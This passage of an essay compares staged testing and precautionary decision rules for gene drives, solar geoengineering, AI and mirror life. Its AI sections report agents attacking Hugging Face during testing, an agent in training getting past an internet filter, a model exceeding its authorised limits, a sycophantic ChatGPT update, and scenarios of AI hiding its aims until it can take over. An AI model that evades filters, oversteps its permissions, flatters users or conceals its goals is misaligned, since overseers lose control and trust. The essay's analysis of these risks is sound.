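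A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes on to most or all of its offspring instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Some drives would make the mosquitoes unable to carry the disease, and others would reduce their numbers.

A drive can spread through a whole population from a small release. Suppose every mosquito with the drive passes it to all its offspring, and let *p* be the share of gene copies that contain it. Only mosquitoes with two ordinary copies can then pass on an ordinary one, so each generation squares the ordinary share. After *n* generations, that share is

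(1 − *p*)^(2ⁿ).

If the drive starts at 1 in 1,000, it will reach about 64 per cent after ten generations and 98 per cent after twelve, which might take a year in mosquitoes. This calculation ignores distance, resistance to the drive and any harm it does to its carriers. But *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (Noble and colleagues, 2018) allowed for resistance and still found that releasing a few organisms could often spread a drive widely.

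The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends moving from laboratory cages to confined trials and then to open releases in stages. Target Malaria, a research group working in Africa, has also divided its programme by type of mosquito. In 2019, it released several thousand mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso, including sterile modified males. In August 2025, it released fertile modified males that had mostly male offspring but still carried no gene drive. Burkina Faso's government suspended the project later that month. By the end of 2025, no researchers had reported releasing a gene-drive mosquito into the wild.

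From the early stages, researchers learned how modified mosquitoes survive and travel, and how to work with local people. They could not learn how a gene drive behaves in the wild, because a modification that dies out is a poor guide to one that spreads. Experiments with gene drives in caged mosquitoes come closer to showing this. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues reported that a drive had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. But a cage has no predators, competing species or neighbouring populations.

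Reversing the release of a gene drive would also be difficult. Researchers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would leave its own genetic change behind and might fail. Some have designed drives that stop spreading after several generations or spread only when people release very large numbers of modified organisms. These could make a real staged trial possible, although a trial of a drive that stays local would give limited evidence about one that spreads further.

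An irreversible change is not necessarily a catastrophe. Only a few of the roughly 3,500 mosquito species carry most malaria, and losing one might do little harm to anything else. More people also die of malaria during any delay. But the claim that the loss would do little harm relies on ecology, because the staged trials so far have not tested it.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The most widely studied method is to spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they form a haze of tiny droplets. Robock and colleagues (2010) argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* that small trials cannot show how the climate would respond.

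Researchers can spray a small amount of material into clean air and watch the droplets form. But at full scale they would keep adding material to an existing haze, and some of it would make the old droplets larger instead of forming new ones. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. To measure this growth, researchers would need a haze to spray into, and they could not keep one in place.

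The effect on the climate would be even harder to measure, because temperatures vary naturally. If the world's average temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, researchers would need roughly 16 years with the haze and 16 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cooling of 0.1 °C. A trial a tenth as strong would take about 1,600 years of each. Global warming would complicate the comparison further. Robock and colleagues concluded that a useful test would have to be large and last at least a decade, and that it might disrupt rainfall and food production while it ran.

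Volcanoes provide some of the missing evidence. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree, so the method can almost certainly lower temperatures. But Pinatubo's haze mostly cleared within a few years, and a single eruption is weak evidence about the effects of decades of continuous spraying.

In 2015, David Keith and Douglas MacMartin proposed that governments start with very little spraying, increase it slowly and adjust it as they learned. This has a clear advantage over starting at full strength, since the droplets fall out within a year or two if spraying stops. But rainfall in a particular region varies far more than the world's average temperature, so governments might expand the programme for decades before they knew whether it had weakened a monsoon.

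Stopping also becomes more dangerous over time. If greenhouse gases keep building up while the haze hides their effect, much of the hidden warming will arrive within a decade or two of a sudden stop. Early trials are therefore easy to reverse but reveal almost nothing about the climate, and any later trials that could reveal much more would be harder to abandon. Researchers have made little progress even with early trials. A Harvard team gave up its best-known planned experiment in 2024 without releasing any particles. The following year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments.

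### Iterative deployment of AI

AI developers call their version of staging "iterative deployment". In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse of each before releasing the next. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that real use reveals problems a laboratory would miss, because developers can't predict everything people will do with a model. He also argued that gradual releases give governments and the public time to adapt, whereas a company working in secret might one day release something far more powerful than anyone was ready for.

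This works for some faults. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's standard tests had not detected the change, but users noticed almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The harm was visible, most of it was minor, and OpenAI could restore the old version because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have recalled a model that people had downloaded.

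Iterative deployment reveals less about faults that only a more capable model would have. For example, if a model can't design a dangerous virus, its clean record provides little reassurance about a successor that can.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this point to the loss of human control in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that are too weak to take over. If a developer builds one that is strong enough, the methods that worked on weaker systems must also work on it, in a situation that no earlier system has faced. If they fail, nobody will be able to improve them afterward. Yudkowsky has called this attempt the "first critical try".

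The book compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground but can't repair it after launch, and probes built by careful teams have still failed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be much harder, because developers train AI systems without understanding in detail how they work. A system with hidden aims might also behave well for as long as it expected to lose. In that case, *x* in the earlier formula would be 1 until the critical stage, and the safe record would not reduce the prior doubt at all.

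In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepted that people might have to succeed on the first critical try, but argued that they could still learn something beforehand. Researchers can deliberately produce smaller versions of the feared problem. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Experiments like this show which methods fail on current models, so developers can discard those methods before relying on them.

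There may also be no single critical try, because abilities could grow gradually and a system might act while its chance of success was still small. If it tried to take over with a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 90 per cent chance that people survived to see the attempt fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait until they could escape detection. But a system that could judge its chances well would have a reason to wait, so people can't rely on seeing a failed attempt first as a warning.

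Both sides seem partly right. Experiments on weaker systems can lower the prior doubt, perhaps by a lot, but they don't test a system that could take over. The two sides disagree mainly about how well the lessons carry over to such a system. Developers can influence this, although John Wentworth's essay on failures of iterative design treats it largely as a fact about the problem. Developers can increase a model's abilities in smaller steps, repeat the same experiments after each one, and restrict what a new model can access until they have studied it. This makes each stage more like the next. It also takes time, which a company may be unwilling to spend if its competitors don't.

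AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

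OpenAI later shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

But a gradual public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents broke in while OpenAI was testing them. For systems that can act on their own, training and internal testing are stages of deployment, and developers need to limit them as carefully as a release. OpenAI tightened its controls after July. Even so, on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company stopped that training run and paused other work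 in which its most capable models used tools.

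## Rules for deciding while the evidence is thin

People often have to decide about a technology before they can learn from records, tests or calculations how dangerous it is. A decision rule can settle who has to provide the missing evidence, how much is enough, and what should happen in the meantime.

### Three precautionary rules

People use the name "precautionary principle" for at least three different rules. The mildest comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still decide that the measures cost too much, and the declaration sets no minimum for the strength of the evidence of a threat.

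A stricter rule makes the developer show that a technology is safe. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. Most countries already apply this rule to new medicines. How strict the rule is depends on how much proof regulators require, and no developer can meet it if they require proof that no harm is possible.

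The strictest rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Always following it would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limited it to certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can forbid an activity just by imagining a disaster.

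Gardiner's conditions make the rule much more sensible but harder to apply. Calling an outcome realistic already involves a rough judgement of its probability, which the decision-makers are supposed to lack. And few people would say they care little about the gains from a technology that might cure a disease.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, releasing a gene drive might damage an ecosystem, while holding it back might let people die of malaria. A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm would forbid both.

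Sunstein thought that people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and they pay more attention to losses than to missed gains and to technological risks than to natural ones. The principle then seems to give clear advice, but the advice comes from whichever danger they had already noticed. (Wildavsky similarly argued that nobody can identify the people who die because of a ban.) Sunstein still supported a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

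Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the objection works only against badly specified versions of the principle. A usable version has to state how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. Steel also required the response to be proportionate, which involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

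People who apply the precautionary principle consistently have to choose a sensible standard of evidence for harm. If every conceivable harm counts, the principle forbids cutting greenhouse gas emissions as well as producing them, because somebody can imagine a catastrophe that the cuts would cause. If only harms with a scientifically credible mechanism count, the case for cutting emissions remains, because climate scientists can explain how warming could become catastrophic and nobody has a comparable explanation of how gradual cuts could.

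This seems a good answer to the charge that the principle always contradicts itself. It helps less when both sides involve a credible serious harm, as with malaria. People then have to compare the sizes and probabilities of the two harms, which is what they hoped to avoid by adopting a precautionary rule.

### Ruin and ordinary loss

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and four colleagues, argues that people should apply the precautionary principle only to risks of ruin, meaning losses from which nobody can recover. For ordinary losses, it accepts weighing costs against benefits.

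Averages can be misleading when ruin is possible. Suppose a technology increases the world's wealth by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation. Average wealth across all possible futures would grow by 8.9 per cent a year, so a cost-benefit analysis would favour using the technology indefinitely. After 500 years, however, civilisation would have survived in only about 0.7 per cent of those futures. An investor can get close to the average by spreading money over many gambles, but humanity can't do the same because it has only one future.

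Taleb and his colleagues also separated local harm from harm that can spread through a whole connected system. They thought people could manage nuclear power with ordinary methods, at least on a small scale, because an accident damages a limited area. They wanted to apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which they feared could spread and damage ecosystems worldwide.

Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain eventually if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is only about 2 per cent. Doing nothing can also carry a risk of ruin. For example, a society that gave up biotechnology might be less able to stop a natural pandemic.

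Their choice of example, genetically modified crops, was more controversial. Many biologists saw no credible way such crops could cause a global catastrophe, and a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that they were less safe to eat than other crops. Taleb and his colleagues could correctly reply that a few decades without harm are weak evidence about rare disasters, but the same reply would work as a defense of any fear about a new technology. Even if ruin deserves special treatment, someone still has to judge which technologies could plausibly cause it.

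### How little probability justifies investigation

A danger can deserve investigation long before the evidence is good enough to ban the technology. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. He meant the title as a slogan that would be as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

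Some institutions already apply this principle by treating false alarms and misses differently. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Simple arithmetic shows why the bar for investigating is lower than the bar for banning. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. If the danger is real, suppose an investigation would have a chance *q* of finding and averting it. An investigation that costs *c* is worth paying for, on average, if

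*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $10 million study with a 1 in 100 chance of averting it is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, is above 1 in 100,000. By the same calculation, giving up a technology worth $1 trillion is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 in 100, even if giving it up would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Between those two probabilities, people should study the danger without banning the technology. Both thresholds would be lower if the catastrophe ended civilisation, because no sum of money measures that loss well.

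Price mainly criticized a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI was already doing harm. He objected that several leading researchers thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the possibility so confidently. He did not claim that a catastrophe would happen. He also saw no need to choose between present and future dangers, since the same laws and institutions have to deal with both.

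He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. That seems lenient, because a crash kills a few hundred people at most. Kent applied much the same reasoning when he criticized the collider safety reviews, and reached a limit many millions of times lower.

The principle is easy to abuse, because anyone can lower the bar by describing a bigger disaster. Price's safeguard is to listen to people with relevant expertise, and not to doubt them merely because their advice is unwelcome or conflicts with someone's interests. This rules out most invented dangers, but experts can also disagree, as they do about AI. Price says the side dismissing the danger then has the heavier burden of proof. That is reasonable when the proposal is only to investigate, but much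 less so when it is an expensive ban, because a mistaken ban can also lead to deaths.

### Option value

Waiting can be worthwhile even if deploying a technology today seems better than never deploying it, because an irreversible choice removes the chance to choose differently after learning more. Option value is the benefit of keeping that chance. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this reason for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

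Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, deploying it in either period eventually causes a loss of 150.

| Choice | Result if safe (90 per cent) | Result if dangerous (10 per cent) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
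| Wait one period, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 10 | −140 | −5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now is worth 5 on average, so it beats never deploying. But waiting is worth 9 if people learn the truth in the meantime, because they avoid the loss and give up only the first period's benefit. If they learn nothing, the risk in the second period is still 10 per cent and only one period of benefit is left. Their best choice is then not to deploy, so waiting is worth 0.

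Henry showed that analysts make a predictable mistake if they replace an uncertain future with its average. In this example, they would see a technology worth 5 now or −5 later and deploy it immediately. They would miss the option of waiting and using it only if it turned out to be safe.

Imperfect tests can also justify waiting. Suppose people spend the first period on tests that safe technologies always pass. Waiting is better on average than deploying now if the tests would catch a dangerous technology at least 71 per cent of the time; otherwise, deploying now is better.

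Delay is useful only when people can learn about the danger without deploying the technology, for example from laboratory experiments, natural analogues or other people's experience. A moratorium amounts to a ban if nobody studies the danger while it lasts, and its supporters should then justify it as a ban.

Option value, the value of keeping a choice open, can also be a reason to act. People who die during a delay can't benefit from a later cure, and a competitor may deploy the technology everywhere while a country waits. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that option value exists, but its size depends on which choice actually stays open.

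### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to make the argument even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

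The method is now attracting interest in AI, where developers have no agreed standard for how much safety work is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a safety case can make anyone. It starts from an existing outline of a developer's argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to make cyberattacks much worse.

The safety case is a tree of claims, with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk at the top. The developer divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In one hypothetical branch, the developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on noticing the attack within a day, revising the safety case, and switching the system off within a day of finding that the safety claim no longer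 holds. It also assumes no delay between these steps, which is easy to forget.

Barrett and colleagues add the doubts to the same diagram as "defeaters". A defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is sound. The developer might, for example, show that it had successfully rehearsed the shutdown. A critic could reply that executives would hesitate to switch off a profitable product in a real emergency, so the rehearsal is weak evidence of what they would do. The developer must then answer the doubt, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk.

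Barrett and colleagues used a small language model in place of human experts to put probabilities on such doubts. They ran 50 copies of it in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, showed each copy a summary of the others' answers, and let it revise its estimate over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, they found the results better calibrated than human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The copies then estimated probabilities of 62 to 73 per cent for seven of the eight doubts about the cyber safety case, including 67 per cent for the doubt that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down. Their estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the developers' training, was only 19 per cent.

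Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar answers, which shows that it is repeatable but not that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove most of these doubts with more work, so it is better to read the figures as a list of what to fix.

Their clearest finding needs no language model. They took a small part of the safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and each has probability *c*, then 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion requires

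*c*⁷ = 0.95,

so *c* must be about 99.3 per cent. If developers were only 95 per cent sure of each component, they could be only about 70 per cent sure of them all. A complete safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about the future, such as whether executives would obey an emergency plan.

A 5 per cent doubt about a safety argument can easily matter more than a tiny calculated risk, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders, although it is not the same as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Developers can reduce the doubt by supporting the same claim with several independent arguments.

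Many engineers distrust such numbers. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. The researchers who devised the calculation also warn that its totals mean little on their own and are useful mainly for comparing arguments.

A more serious danger is that developers write safety cases about their own products and know which conclusion they want, so they are prone to motivated reasoning. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years. They had treated the work largely as paperwork and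 missed a serious fire risk in the design.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to refute its safety case. This helps only if they have access to the evidence and someone can refuse permission when they succeed. Otherwise, the safety case can become a more elaborate way for the developer to reassure itself.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Biologists tried a moratorium soon after they learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments.

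About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the general pause with graded precautions. They still ruled out a few kinds of experiment. The rest could go ahead in laboratories whose security matched the possible danger, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976.

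The precautions let researchers test the fears. In one experiment in a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria hardly ever caused an infection and were far less dangerous than the virus. Other studies found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium survived poorly in the human gut. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1979 and again in the following years.

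This is close to the favourable case in the table, because waiting did little harm and biologists learned a great deal. Asilomar was less complete than its reputation suggests, since the participants largely left deliberate misuse aside. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said the alarm had been a mistake, but he could say so partly because researchers had done the experiments.

### Mirror life

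Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems, because immune systems, viruses and predators identify their targets partly by shape and might not recognise it.

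Biologists once welcomed the idea of making mirror cells. In *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, DeMarco reports that John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled a 2018 workshop where none of the 80 or 90 specialists present thought they were a bad idea. Several groups then received funding to start work. *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, had even presented mirror organisms' difference from ordinary life as a safety feature, because they would interact little with other species. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* explains that early enthusiasts overlooked the danger of an organism that reproduces and that nothing else can break down.

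*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have produced mirror DNA, mirror proteins and some of a cell's machinery, but no mirror organism that can reproduce. DeMarco gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars for making one. AI might shorten the timeline, although current models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from.

The scientists behind the warning recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. They did not ask for a ban on mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after another meeting at Asilomar, two of the scientists behind the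 warning wrote in Think Global Health.

At the time of the first Asilomar conference, in the 1970s, biologists could test weakened versions of the organisms they feared. Nobody can safely do the same with mirror bacteria. Weakened mirror bacteria might evolve to survive, or someone might restore the missing abilities, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and even very secure laboratories have accidents. Because a test would require making the feared organism itself, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) aims to stop anyone from making it. According to the summary reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand.

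Critics dispute whether mirror bacteria would spread at all. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, used population models to test whether the bacteria could establish themselves in existing ecosystems. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that natural cells outcompeted mirror ones in the models. According to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, the main obstacle is food, because mirror organisms could not use most of the nutrients that other organisms produce.

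A rebuttal on Hypothesis, a site for commenting on web pages, apparently concerns the same preprint. Its objection is that many of the models give natural and mirror bacteria the same death rate. Suppose natural bacteria in a lake multiply at a rate of 1 per day and die at the same rate, almost entirely from viruses and predators. Mirror bacteria, with little to eat, might multiply at only 0.1 per day. They would soon vanish if they also died at 1 per day, but if nothing attacked them and they died at 0.05 per day, their numbers would double every two weeks. According to the rebuttal, mirror bacteria can invade when the preprint's own models include a predator that attacks only natural bacteria.

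The disagreement is therefore largely about whether escaping predators would make up for a shortage of food. Biologists can study parts of this without making a mirror cell, for example by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness, or how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. A moratorium on the organism can still have option value if researchers do this work, though their results may never be as convincing as the tests of the 1970s.

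Other scientists object to restrictions this early. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist in Hangzhou, wrote in *Nature* that the debate had shifted abruptly towards hard limits on basic research while many questions remained open. *Mirror Life* reports that he compares a halt now to banning alternating current before electrification. The biochemist Sven Klussmann also told *Nature* that research should not be restricted too early, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Debate Whether to Halt Type of Research*. Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist, pointed out that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body can detect them. British government advisers noted that the reversed structure of mirror bacteria might also make it harder for them to infect cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

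These are good reasons to doubt that a mirror bacterium would destroy life on Earth, but they are much weaker reasons to make one. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes the gravity of the threat as uncertain but still recommends prevention, because chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicine without a mirror organism. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* proposes asking, before any very dangerous experiment, whether it addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity. Making a mirror bacterium seems unlikely to pass this test. A ban on the organism also meets most of Gardiner's conditions, since nobody has reliable probabilities and the lost benefits are small. The critics dispute whether the threat meets his requirement that the feared outcome be realistic.

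A ban on the earlier steps would be harder to justify. Zhu wants to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could greatly speed up drug discovery. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

It is also unclear how many people would have to be persuaded. According to Think Global Health, no scientist is known to still have the long-term goal of creating mirror life, but RAND's summary says that some laboratories have stated that goal. KZ24 reports that specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026, and that *The Economist* has urged governments to refuse funding for mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical ingredients. RAND thinks secrecy would be impossible and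 destabilising, and wants the United States to begin by working with China, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the race it was meant to prevent.
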